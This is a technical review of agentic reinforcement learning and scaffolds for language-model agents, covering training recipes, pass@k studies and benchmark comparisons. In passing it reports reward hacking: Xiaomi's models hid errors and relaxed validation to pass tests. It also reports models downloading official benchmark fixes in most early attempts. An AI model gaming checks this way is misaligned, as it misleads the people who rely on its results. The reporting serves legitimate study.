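During this training, MiMo-V2.6-Pro rose from 58.4% to 72.6% on the DeepSWE benchmark, and the smaller model rose from 48.7% to 65.7%. These are large gains for models whose mid-training already included agent trajectories. The models also used more tokens as training went on, so some of the improvement may come from working longer on each task.

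The K2 team trained five separate experts from the mid-trained version of its largest model, which has 375 billion parameters. Three practised agentic work, and the other two practised single answers:

| Expert | Attempts per task | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 32 | BrowseComp | 59.2% | 62.5% |
| Tool use | 128 | τ³-Banking (customer service) | 11.0% | 24.0% |
| Knowledge work | 32 | GDPval (professional documents) | 45.2% | 58.7% |
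| Reasoning, single answers | 16 | Humanity's Last Exam | 15.9% | 20.5% |
| Instruction following, single answers | 8 | IFBench | 53.0% | 60.7% |

The hypothesis predicts larger gains on agentic tasks than on single answers. The average gains fit this, at about 10 points on agentic tasks and 6 on single answers, but the search expert gained less than either single-answer expert. The experts also differed in their data and amount of training. The starting model was not a chat checkpoint, since its mid-training had included agent trajectories.

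Learning to make valid tool calls helps explain these gains but cannot account for all of them. At first, 32.2% of the knowledge-work expert's attempts contained a malformed tool call or a call to a nonexistent tool. The rate fell to 0.1%, with nearly all of the drop in the first 30 steps. About half of the rise in training reward came from avoiding penalties for such errors. The tool-use expert made almost no malformed calls to begin with, yet its score on τ³-Banking more than doubled.

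The search expert's progress is less certain. Its average reward rose from 55.4% to 61.8%, but this excludes attempts that ran out of context. If those attempts count as failures, the reward rose only from 47.6% to 47.9%. The share of those attempts grew from 14.3% to 22.4%, and most of the text in a typical trajectory came from search results.

### Training across several interfaces

Models trained in one scaffold often do worse in another, so developers now vary the interface. The K2 team changes the names of tools, the names and order of their arguments, and the wording of the instructions. All attempts in a group use the same version of the interface, so differences in reward come from the model's behaviour rather than from an easier interface. During mid-training, the team also combines three ways of describing tools with three ways of writing tool calls.

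Xiaomi found production scaffolds unsuitable for training because they contain many extra instructions that the reward does not measure, and the model learns to ignore them. It built several simple scaffolds instead. In one experiment, Xiaomi trained a model in four simple scaffolds and tested it in three others, including Codex and Claude Code. The average DeepSWE score in those three rose from about 50% to 66%, and the gap between them and the training scaffolds narrowed. Much of what the model learned must therefore carry over to other interfaces.

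### Supervised training alongside reinforcement learning

A model can also become a good agent through supervised training alone. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a fully open 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics and web search whose reported agentic scores all come from a supervised checkpoint. The model's later reinforcement learning covered mathematics, code and general tasks. Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) used only supervised fine-tuning to train TerminalHorizon-27B from Qwen3.5-27B in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*.

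| Recipe | Agentic reinforcement learning | Agent trajectories in other stages | Scores around agentic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MiMo-V2.6*, Pro | Coding, design, tool use, cybersecurity | Mid-training | DeepSWE: 58.4%, then 72.6% |
| *K2-Horizon*, 375B | Search, tool use, knowledge work | Mid-training and later fine-tuning | Terminal-Bench 2.1: 37.8%, then 46.1%, then 70.2% |
| *ZGCM-1*, 7B | None for the reported scores | Mid-training and fine-tuning | BrowseComp: 19.4% afterwards |
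| Zou and colleagues, 27B | None in this recipe | Fine-tuning | Terminal-Bench 2.0: 41.6%, then 55.8% |

The three K2-Horizon scores come from the model at the end of mid-training, the model made by merging the five experts, and the final release after supervised fine-tuning. None of the experts had practised tasks like those in Terminal-Bench, so the first gain of 8 points suggests that skills carried over from other domains. Fine-tuning then added 24 points. The K2 team also released two medium-sized models with no reinforcement learning, which scored 58.6% and 62.6%.

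The team's records show what the fine-tuning changed. The test uses a scaffold called Terminus-2, in which the agent works in a continuous terminal session. When a command was slow to finish, the model often tried to interrupt it again and again:

| Behaviour on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | After mid-training | After reinforcement learning and merging | Final release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with a loop of interruptions | 12.9% | 11.6% | Below 1% |
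| Replies rejected for their format, per attempt | 1.49 | 3.26 | 0.11 |
| Average number of turns | 43.6 | Not given | 24.9 |

Neither mid-training nor reinforcement learning had included trajectories from Terminus-2. The terminal data from the last stage of mid-training had 446 turns in which the screen had not changed since the previous command, and the agent did not wait in any of them. In the fine-tuning trajectories, the agent waited in 70.1% of such turns, and the model learned to wait after fine-tuning.

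This is a format mismatch within agentic training. After extensive practice with tools, the model still lacked a simple habit that one kind of terminal requires. The hypothesis attributes such gaps to chat data, but in this case agent data for other settings also left a gap. However, the fine-tuning used 330 billion tokens, including trajectories by DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, and may have taught many other skills.

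### Does agentic training need general data?

The ZGCM team compared training on general supervised examples first and then only on agentic ones with mixing the two throughout. Mixing produced the better agent, and the team concludes that agent-only tuning harms agentic performance because agents also rely on reasoning and following instructions. Only 3.5% of the examples in its final dataset were agentic.

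This agrees with the AgentTuning ablation, in which training on trajectories alone made the smaller models much worse. The ZGCM team also found that agents did much worse when the tool format in training differed from the one in use, so it matched the formats for each type of task. Xiaomi and the K2 team instead trained their models to handle varied formats.

Zou and colleagues did not find the same harm when they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on 2,852 terminal trajectories and no general data. The model's scores rose on four tests of other agentic work and on all five tests of general reasoning, although some of the reasoning gains were tiny, such as one or two extra problems out of 30 on the AIME mathematics contests.

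The different starting points probably explain the disagreement. Qwen3.5-27B had already been through general post-training, and a few thousand examples were not enough to erase its effects. ZGCM-1 was still learning to answer questions and follow instructions during its supervised stage. General data seems essential when building an agent from a mid-trained model, but a model that has already had general post-training can apparently tolerate a small amount of purely agentic tuning.

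### Where coverage is heavy

Coding has by far the most training tasks. It has a 68% share at Xiaomi, and the K2 team collected about 73,000 software tasks and 59,000 terminal tasks from public sources alone, though some may be duplicates. The team used these tasks to generate fine-tuning trajectories for its larger models. Coding tasks are relatively easy to produce because GitHub has many real bugs with known fixes.

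Web search is also well covered. A developer can start from a fact, build a question that takes several searches to answer, and check the agent's answer against that fact. The ZGCM team collected 20,217 research trajectories and about 60,000 software trajectories. Moonshot and the K2 team both used reinforcement learning to train models on search.

Agentic reinforcement learning now also covers a substantial amount of office work and customer service. The K2 team used 5,600 tasks in which the agent produces documents or other files, and Xiaomi built thousands of environments with local copies of business software. These copies reset instantly and never change unexpectedly, which makes training practical but leaves out some of the problems agents face with real services.

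All of these figures come from developers that publish their methods, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI may train on a different mixture.

### Where coverage is thin

Tasks with unclear goals are rare partly because developers remove them. A reward is reliable only if the instructions and the check agree. Xiaomi therefore revises or deletes tests that enforce anything missing from the instructions, and looks for ambiguous grading criteria by checking whether different judges agree. Zou and colleagues likewise keep requirements that the agent can't discover out of their checks. These rules are sensible, but they exclude the ordinary situation in which someone doesn't know exactly what they want.

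One exception is part of the K2 team's tool-use training, in which a language model plays a user who answers clarifying questions and provides more information along the way. This can teach agents when to ask, which may help correct the chat habit of asking when nobody is there. But the developer fixes the simulated user's goal in advance, so the agent only has to uncover the goal, not help someone form one.

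Agentic reinforcement learning has covered hard-to-check work less thoroughly than its share of training tasks suggests. A test suite can confirm that code runs, but not that other people can maintain it. Xiaomi found that models trained on test results without a quality grader began to hide errors, relax validation and add unnecessary code to increase their chance of passing. Adding a grader that compared successful solutions led to smaller and more precise code changes. In scientific research or business strategy, even a good grader may not be able to tell which result is best until much later.

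The public data also contains little very long work. Zou and colleagues took 300 tasks from each of several open terminal datasets and had the same model attempt them under the same conditions. Even among datasets designed for terminal agents, most tasks needed only a few turns:

| Dataset | Average turns | Turns at the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals | 3.9 | 5 |
| Terminal-Lego | 4.5 | 7 |
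| TMax | 9.7 | 14 |
| TerminalTraj | 12.6 | 26 |
| CLI-Gym | 15.6 | 30 |
| TerminalHorizon | 52.8 | 98 |

To make the TerminalHorizon tasks longer, Zou and colleagues had an independent agent attempt each one and looked for work that was already done in the environment. If a task was supposed to involve writing a function but the function was already there, they rebuilt the environment without it. They then extended the tasks with new requirements that depended on earlier results.

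Fine-tuning on the resulting small dataset raised Qwen3.5-27B by 14.2 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, to 55.8%. Another group had reached 52.8% with the same model and scaffold but more than ten times as many trajectories. Long examples may be more useful than many short ones, although the datasets also differ in other ways. The gain also suggests that Qwen3.5-27B, already a capable agent, could still improve with little data. Part of the gain may be new skill learned from the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which generated the trajectories.

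Zou and colleagues also gave both versions of the model 12 hours to improve a method for combining three-dimensional scans. The original stopped after 12 minutes because it had scored well on a measure it had designed itself, which missed parts of the scene. The tuned model kept experimenting, found this weakness and finished with a hidden test score 27% higher. This is only one research task, but it shows that an agent that handles short tasks well can still leave nearly all of a long time limit unused.

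## Does agentic reinforcement learning draw out ability or add it?

Agentic reinforcement learning appears to both draw out ability and add it. On problems that need a single answer, it mostly makes a model reliable at solving problems it could already solve with enough attempts. On tasks with several dependent steps, trained agents also solve problems that their starting models failed in dozens of attempts. There is less evidence for this second effect, and the starting models might well have taken many of the same individual steps.

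Whether training draws out ability or adds it affects how we read a low agentic score. Suppose training raises a chat model's score from 20% to 50%. If the model could already do the extra tasks occasionally, the 30-point gain came from untapped ability, and a method that uses less compute might have recovered some of it. If training taught the model to do those tasks, 20% was a fair measure of the earlier model, and reaching 50% required the training.

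### Single answers

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested models on mathematics, programming and questions about images before and after reinforcement learning. They used pass@k with up to 1,024 attempts per problem, because they counted a problem as within a model's reach if the model solved it even once. The trained models were well ahead on a single attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them, usually at tens or hundreds of attempts.

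Longer training made this pattern stronger. These are the results for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, trained on problems from Omni-MATH, a set of competition mathematics:

| Training steps | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
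| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Training nearly tripled the model's single-attempt success rate on Omni-MATH, but the share of problems it could solve within 256 attempts fell by five percentage points. A 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME contest at least once, while the trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, likewise found that more questions lost a correct solution after training than gained one.

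A model with hundreds of attempts might reach the right number through faulty reasoning. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one answer contained valid reasoning. Guessing also can't explain the programming results, since a program must pass a set of tests.

A smaller experiment in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Even before training, the model could solve every one of them within 64 attempts. The gains from majority-vote training described earlier are also consistent with training drawing out existing ability, since that method can only strengthen answers a model already gives.

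Pass@k can also detect new ability. Yue and colleagues tested a model fine-tuned on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, and it solved more problems than the base model at every number of attempts. They therefore attributed their reinforcement learning results to the limits of the methods at the time, and suggested that training over many turns with an environment might overcome those limits.

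### Counting turns as well as attempts

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested that suggestion. An agent can fail because it had too few attempts or because each attempt was too short, so they limited both. PASS@(k,T) is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows at most T rounds of interaction. They drew n attempts at each problem and counted the c_T successes:

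PASS@(k,T) = 1 − C(n − c_T, k) / C(n, k)

This is the ordinary pass@k estimate, calculated separately for each limit on turns. With T = 0, the agent can't use its tool. When k equals n, the result for one problem is 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise.

The starting model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions. It could use one tool, a search over ten paragraphs, two of which held the facts it needed. Half of the search questions required the agent to compare two things, which it could look up in either order. The other half were "bridge" questions, where the first search supplies the subject of the second. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, the agent must first find out who directed it.

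Zhai and colleagues trained two versions of the model on the same 200 questions. One used reinforcement learning, with a reward for an exactly correct answer, and the other used supervised fine-tuning on one demonstration per question. They tested every model on 100 new questions of each type, with 64 attempts per question and up to five searches per attempt. As a control, they also tested the models on 100 mathematics problems with no tool.

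| Type of problem | Starting model solved | Reinforcement learning: solved (gained, lost) | Supervised tuning: solved (gained, lost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 84 (3, 3) | 89 (5, 0) |
| Comparison questions | 82 | 86 (5, 1) | 85 (5, 2) |
| Bridge questions | 77 | 81 (5, 1) | 73 (3, 7) |

On bridge questions, the model trained with reinforcement learning outperformed the starting model only when both had more than about four attempts. It succeeded 33.5% of the time with one attempt, compared with 36.3% for the starting model, but was four percentage points ahead with 64. This is the reverse of the pattern in mathematics, and the paper concludes that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do.

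### A difference of a few questions

Five gains against one loss is weak evidence for such a conclusion. If training had no effect and each changed result were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. A similar split appeared in the mathematics control, where supervised tuning "gained" five problems and lost none, although neither version was trained on mathematics.

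The measured gain also depended on when the model was tested. After 850 of the 1,000 training steps, the model solved 78 bridge questions, only one more than the starting model. Most of the reported gain therefore appeared in the last 150 steps, when the average training reward showed no upward trend.

Failing all 64 attempts also doesn't mean that the starting model can't solve a question. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about an even chance of failing 64 times in a row. So the starting model might have solved some of the five "new" questions with a few hundred attempts.

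The comparison between the two training methods provides stronger evidence. The reinforcement-learning model solved nine bridge questions that the supervised model did not, and the reverse happened only once. A split this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Zhai and colleagues attribute the difference to the learning signal, because both methods used the same questions.

But the two methods differed in other ways. A script built the demonstrations from the dataset's answer notes and used stock phrases for the reasoning, so they were poor examples of how to think about a search result. Supervised tuning took about 12 minutes, and reinforcement learning took about 55 hours. The supervised model also became repetitive, which reduces the benefit of extra attempts. In 64 attempts, it averaged about 15 different series of searches, compared with 40 for the starting model and 46 for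 the reinforcement-learning model. The result is good evidence against this kind of supervised tuning, but earlier comparisons showed that training on trajectories from strong agents can raise scores a great deal.

The claim that the gain is specific to dependent searches has less support. Comparison questions showed the same five gains and one loss, even though they don't need a chain of searches. Many bridge questions didn't need one either. When Zhai and colleagues allowed only one search, the starting model still solved 67 of the 100 within 64 attempts, presumably by guessing the missing fact or already knowing it.

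The transcripts of the five newly solved bridge questions give some idea of what changed. The starting model usually found the right first paragraph, then reworded the question, searched too narrowly or picked out the wrong name. The trained model began with almost the same search but copied the correct name into the next one. It did not learn to make longer chains of searches, since both models stopped benefiting from extra ones after about two. Zhai and colleagues say that training reweighted strategies the model already had, which fits poorly with their claim that it taught the model new capabilities.

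### Better after mistakes

A later and larger study found the same advantage in more settings. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues trained 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on several interactive tasks, then gave the trained and starting models up to 128 attempts at each test problem. The trained models stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew. This held for three training algorithms, for two models from other families, and on Terminal-Bench. However, the starting models might still overtake the trained ones with more than 128 attempts, since this took hundreds of attempts in some of the mathematics tests.

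If training had improved the models' judgement in general, we would expect them to choose better actions throughout a task. Zhu and colleagues tested this by placing both versions of the 4-billion-parameter model in identical situations and sampling 16 next actions from each. They used two tasks in which they could score individual actions. In FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes, they calculated the exact value of every move. In DeepCoder-MT, where the agent submits a program, sees the test results and revises it, they counted how many tests each submission passed.

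The trained model chose the better action in fewer than half of the situations. Its advantage appeared after something had gone wrong:

| Measure | FrozenLake | DeepCoder-MT |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model chose better, all situations | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| Trained model chose better, after an error | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Starting model finished the task after an error | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Trained model finished the task after an error | 51.3% | 38.5% |

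Zhu and colleagues created these errors artificially, with random bad moves in the game and a small model that damaged the programs. Agents might recover differently from their own mistakes. In a further test on 191 failed tool calls from real runs, the trained model corrected 41.4% on its next action, compared with 27.2% for the starting model. *OpenForgeRL* (2026), a study of agents trained in several scaffolds, also found that reinforcement learning improved error recovery, although it remained the agents' weakest skill.

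Recovery uses up turns, so the advantage should shrink when turns are limited. The next table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's chance of at least one success in eight attempts. The last column is for a model trained with varying turn limits, a method Zhu and colleagues call BudgetMix.

| Task (full limit on turns) | Full limit: starting model | Full limit: trained | Quarter of limit: starting model | Quarter of limit: trained | Quarter of limit: BudgetMix |
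|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (70) | 61.6% | 72.4% | 30.3% | 28.7% | 37.6% |
| DeepCoder-MT (10) | 48.3% | 59.0% | 34.0% | 29.2% | 38.1% |
| BFCL-v3, tool calls (24) | 26.4% | 30.2% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 8.5% |
| InterCode-SQL, database queries (10) | 33.5% | 46.0% | 23.1% | 23.1% | 28.9% |

The trained model led on every task when it had all the turns available, but on none when it had only a quarter of them. The impossibility of solving some problems in so few turns only partly explains this, because a programming or database task can in principle be solved with one correct submission.

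The weaker single steps may be a habit that training encouraged. An agent that can always revise its program gets the same reward for a rough first draft as for a careful one, if it eventually succeeds. BudgetMix gave the agent a reason to write careful early drafts, and it improved scores under tight limits without lowering them at the full limit. So the ordinary training, though also agentic, had left some ability unused.

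### Likely steps in an unlikely sequence

Because the probabilities of the steps multiply, a trained agent can solve tasks that the starting model practically never solves, even if the starting model was already fairly likely to take each step.

Suppose the starting model takes the right action half of the time, and training raises this to 90%. In this simple example every step must be right, and an even chance means a 50% chance of at least one success:

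| Steps in the task | Starting model, one attempt | Starting model, 128 attempts | Trained model, one attempt | Attempts the starting model needs for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Almost 100% | 90% | 1 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 98% | 59% | 22 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 12% | 35% | 710 |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 12% | About 727,000 |

On the one-step task, the starting model can do everything the trained model can if it gets repeated attempts, as in most of the mathematics results. On the twenty-step task, an evaluator who made 128 attempts would almost certainly conclude that the starting model lacked the ability, even though it has the same 50% chance of taking the right action at each step of both tasks.

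This example assumes that training improves every step, which is not what Zhu and colleagues found. Letting the models repair mistakes brings the example closer to their results. Suppose the starting model gets 80% of steps right at first and repairs 20% of its mistakes, while the trained model gets 78% right at first and repairs 70% of its mistakes. With time for repairs, the starting model completes a twenty-step task about 3% of the time and the trained model about 26%. Without time for repairs, the trained model does slightly worse, at 0.7% compared with 1.2%.

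Zhu and colleagues looked for the same effect in real trajectories from Terminal-Bench. They measured each action's negative log-likelihood under the starting model, where a higher number means a less probable action. The average was 12.2 for the trained model's actions and 10.3 for the starting model's, and the two ranges overlapped heavily. Over complete trajectories, the trained model's successes were far more probable under the trained model than under the starting model, with a log-likelihood ratio of about 228, compared with 26 for the starting model's successes. A large difference remained when they compared trajectories of similar length.

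These figures support the explanation but overstate the size of the effect. A ratio of 228 means the trained model was about 10^99 times as likely to produce the trajectory, but that compares the probabilities of one exact text, and the starting model might make the same repair in different words. The ratio also includes the model's written reasoning, which the figures for single actions exclude, so part of the difference could come from a change in how the model writes its reasoning.

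### How training reaches tasks the model never solves

Comparing attempts by their final outcome teaches a model nothing if they all fail, as they almost always would on the twenty-step task above. But a group of 16 attempts at the five-step task would include at least one success about 40% of the time. If practice on short tasks raises the chance of a right step from 50% to 70%, the success rate on ten-step tasks rises from 0.1% to 2.8%, and the model can start learning from ten-step tasks too. Training can therefore move to longer tasks in stages, provided the skill carries over to them.

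Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested this kind of progress using a model whose training data they knew completely. They pretrained a small model on artificial arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied reinforcement learning to problems of different lengths. Pass@1 rose on the lengths covered in pretraining, but pass@128 did not. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the pretrained model could solve only sometimes, raised pass@128 at those lengths. It also raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the pretrained model had almost always failed.

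This could reconcile the mathematics and agent results. Pretraining text contains a great deal of ordinary mathematics, so reinforcement learning adds little beyond reliability. Long agentic tasks are rarer in that text, and reinforcement learning can extend what the model can do if some of them are only just within its ability. The arithmetic model had only 100 million parameters, so the exact conditions may not hold for large models.

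Reinforcement learning doesn't always teach a model to combine skills it already has. Yuan, Chen and colleagues conclude in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that models can acquire new skills during reinforcement learning by combining old ones. But in *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning taught models to solve chains of three to five mathematical problems only if their earlier supervised training had included chains of two. Without those examples it brought no improvement, even though the models could solve the separate parts. *OMEGA* (2025), a mathematics benchmark, also found that training on two skills separately rarely enabled a model to use them together.

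For agents, this makes it doubtful that a chat model which can write a command and explain an error message already has the ability to repair software. It may still need to see or practise short sequences of such steps before reinforcement learning can extend them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) recommends training on complete multi-step tasks because learning separate tool calls may not teach a model to pass the result of one to the next.

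Rewards for partial success also let a model learn from tasks it never completes. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter coding model, on 1,700 tasks. The reward was the share of required checks that the work passed, but it fell to zero if the agent broke anything that had worked before. An attempt that passed 9 of 12 checks therefore earned more than one that passed 3, even if no attempt passed them all.

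The model's score rose from 31.0% to 43.4% on the DeepSWE benchmark, and from 1 to 9 of the 74 tasks in Terminal-Bench 3. Before training, half of its failed DeepSWE attempts had passed at least 86% of the target tests. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model already had most of the knowledge and learned to finish work better. That is plausible, but they compared transcripts only from tasks that the trained model had newly solved, where it was bound to look better at finishing. They also report only one attempt per task, so we don't know how many of the newly solved tasks the earlier model would have solved with more attempts.

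### What should count as latent ability?

Whether these gains were latent in the starting model depends on how "latent" is defined. The loosest definition counts anything the model has some chance of producing. Zhai and colleagues formally define an agent's capability boundary this way, as the problems it would solve at least once in unlimited attempts. But a language model normally gives every possible token some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any answer that fits within its output limit. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even randomly chosen tokens would eventually solve a problem. This definition therefore can't be used to measure headroom, because it makes every ability latent in every model.

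*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025), a theoretical and experimental study of models that run code, uses a stricter definition that ignores outputs whose probability falls below a chosen threshold. In practice, limiting the number of attempts has the same effect, and the ASAP study by Qin and colleagues treats pass@k as a model's attainable capability.

A threshold is useful because anyone can test it and work out the price. If one attempt costs ten cents, 727,000 attempts at a single task cost about $73,000, and someone still has to find the successful one. It would be strange to say that a model can do a task if success takes that much money and checking. However, the result depends on the set-up, since a poor transcript format can push a real ability below the threshold.

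Another option is to call an ability latent if the model is likely to take each step once the earlier steps are done. This explains why a base model that solves nothing from the beginning can often finish a repair that another agent has started, and how fairly short training can have a large effect. But choosing and ordering the steps is much of what makes an agent useful, and models can fail to combine skills they have separately. The definition would also cover almost any ability if the steps were small enough, because even an original proof consists mostly of words that are likely in their context.

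For the hypothesis about chat models, the most useful standard is the resources needed to get the model to do the task reliably. An ability can take impractically many attempts to reach by sampling and still take fairly few to train. Mehta and colleagues used about 14,000 attempts for their whole training run, a small fraction of what the starting model in the example would need for one twenty-step task, and the gains extended to benchmarks outside the training data. By this standard their result counts as headroom, but only for someone who can train a trillion-parameter model on 64 high-end processors. It would be misleading to describe it as headroom that a better prompt could have recovered.

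A standard based on training effort can't distinguish an ability that chat training suppressed from a new skill that was easy to learn. The agent studies don't settle this, because Zhai's model was already instruction-tuned and the Qwen3 models in the other study appear to be Alibaba's post-trained releases too. The pretrained models might have been capable of some of the "new" successes before chat tuning made them less likely. But Yue and colleagues also used instruction-tuned models for their programming and image tests, and those models still caught up after enough attempts. Chat tuning at the start therefore can't by itself explain why the agent results look different.

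## Do prompts and scaffolds still raise the scores of models trained as agents?

On software tasks, changing the scaffold now rarely raises a strong agentic model's score by more than a few points, about as much as the score varies between runs of the same test. Larger gains still occur when an agent gives up early, runs out of context or has a scaffold that suits it badly. The remaining room for improvement may be mostly in tasks unlike those the models were trained on, but there is little evidence for this.

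Some earlier gains were much larger. Pimpale and colleagues (2025) report a 29-point difference between low and high elicitation effort for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified. This is only one model on one benchmark. METR's scaffold work on GPT-4 had gained just eight points, so gains already varied a lot.

### Vendors' scaffolds against METR's own

In February 2026, METR tested whether specialised scaffolds would raise its measurements. Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised Claude Code and Codex for their own models, while METR mostly used two general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. In ReAct, the model repeatedly takes an action and sees the result. In Triframe, before each action, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out the best-rated one.

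A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR compared the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and Claude Code, and of GPT-5 in Triframe and Codex. It resampled the results and counted how often the vendor's scaffold, Claude Code or Codex, came out ahead. Claude Code did so in 50.7% of resamples, close to the 50% expected from two equally good scaffolds. Codex did so in 14.5%, so it probably did worse than Triframe, but the difference was not statistically significant.

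Preliminary tests suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct, a simple loop, and that GPT-5 did better in Triframe, an elaborate scaffold. METR therefore compared each vendor's scaffold with the better of its own two for that model. The result is good evidence that Claude Code adds little to a simple loop for Opus 4.5. It is weaker evidence about how much GPT-5 might gain over a simple loop, because GPT-5's vendor scaffold was compared with Triframe.

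A moderate gain could also have gone unnoticed. METR (2026) estimates that a time horizon could be off by about a factor of two in either direction, though comparisons between models are somewhat more precise. METR also thought that its versions of Claude Code and Codex were a little rough, and that prompts telling agents not to give up might help moderately. It did not test GPT-5-Codex, which might use the Codex scaffold better than GPT-5 does, but it doubted that switching models would more than double the time horizon. Raising the token limit from 8 million to 32 million for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code barely changed the preliminary result.

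In many of the transcripts, GPT-5 in Codex ended its run as if it were in a chat, with a short report to a user who did not exist and offers such as "If you want, I can also commit these changes to git." METR suggests that the model did not recognise that the test was fully automated. The habit may suit Codex's normal use, which is mostly interactive, and an offer made after the work is done may do no harm. Opus 4.5's mistakes were more harmful. In one run it found at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor, but submitted it anyway. In several others, it used most of its limited queries on a script that never printed the answers.

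A vendor's scaffold can also do much worse than a general one. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, it estimated a time horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes in its own scaffold and less than one hour in OpenAI's Codex. Someone who tested the model only in Codex would have seriously underestimated it. The two sets of tasks were not identical, however, and METR suspects that OpenAI designed Codex for a different way of working.

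### Changing the scaffold and changing nothing

An agent's score varies between runs even with the same set-up. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, used this variation as a baseline for comparison. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line, and then repeated many of the runs unchanged. They also cut off internet access, because DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the official fix in 71% of their attempts in early runs.

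Four of the models attempted 445 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Two figures in a cell are two runs of the same set-up:

| Scaffold | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 69.7% | 78.2% | 82.7%, 84.0% | 95.1% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 71.5%, 70.3% | 79.3% | 82.7%, 80.9% | 93.1% |
| OpenCode | 66.6% | 70.1% | 82.9%, 84.3% | 93.4% |

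DeepSeek's results show how a single run can mislead. In the first run, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, and a researcher with only that run would have reported a significant scaffold effect.

Opus 5.5 has little room to improve on these tasks, so Liu and Han's 45 hardest tasks are more informative. Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 of them in three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode. Across all seven models, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of the hard tasks, the same share as rerunning the same model with the same scaffold, while switching models changed 26%. In a separate test with Opus 5, removing Claude Code's file-editing tools, removing its shell or using a release from a year earlier changed the number of hard tasks solved by at most one.

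A few combinations of model and scaffold did make a difference. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed by eight or nine points on the larger set, apparently because of a limit on the length of a single response. When a response hit the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue. OpenCode didn't, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended this way failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode solved 27 of the 45 hardest tasks in both runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. The best scaffold for one model may therefore be a poor choice for another.

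Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, found the same with four scaffolds and six benchmarks. They also recorded whether each run ended normally and left a result that the benchmark could grade. The scaffold with the best task scores was not always the one in which a model's runs most often did both.

Scaffolds differ more consistently in cost. The most expensive one cost three to four times as much as the cheapest with GLM-5.3-Flash, but less than 10% more with Opus 5.5. In an earlier test of two models on 50 command-line tasks, *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found pass rates within eight points of each other but a fortyfold difference in tokens per solved task.

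### Reading the gap between best and worst

Many comparisons report the gap between a model's best and worst scaffold, which tends to exaggerate headroom. Suppose five scaffolds are equally good and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of two points. The best and worst scores will still differ by about 4.7 points on average. With seven scaffolds, the expected gap is 5.4 points. The worst scaffold may also be one that nobody would use by default.

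On *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark where the best set-up passes only 24% of tasks, scores differed by 4.9 points across five scaffolds running GPT-5.5 and by 7.2 points across three running Claude Opus 4.7. They differed by 16.8 points across twelve models in one scaffold. Scaffolds still matter in relative terms, since changing the scaffold raised Opus from 13.2% to 20.4%, but Liu and Han point out that most of these figures come from single runs. On office tasks, *OfficePrism* (2026) found a median gap of 8.6 points between five scaffolds and a maximum of 15.4.

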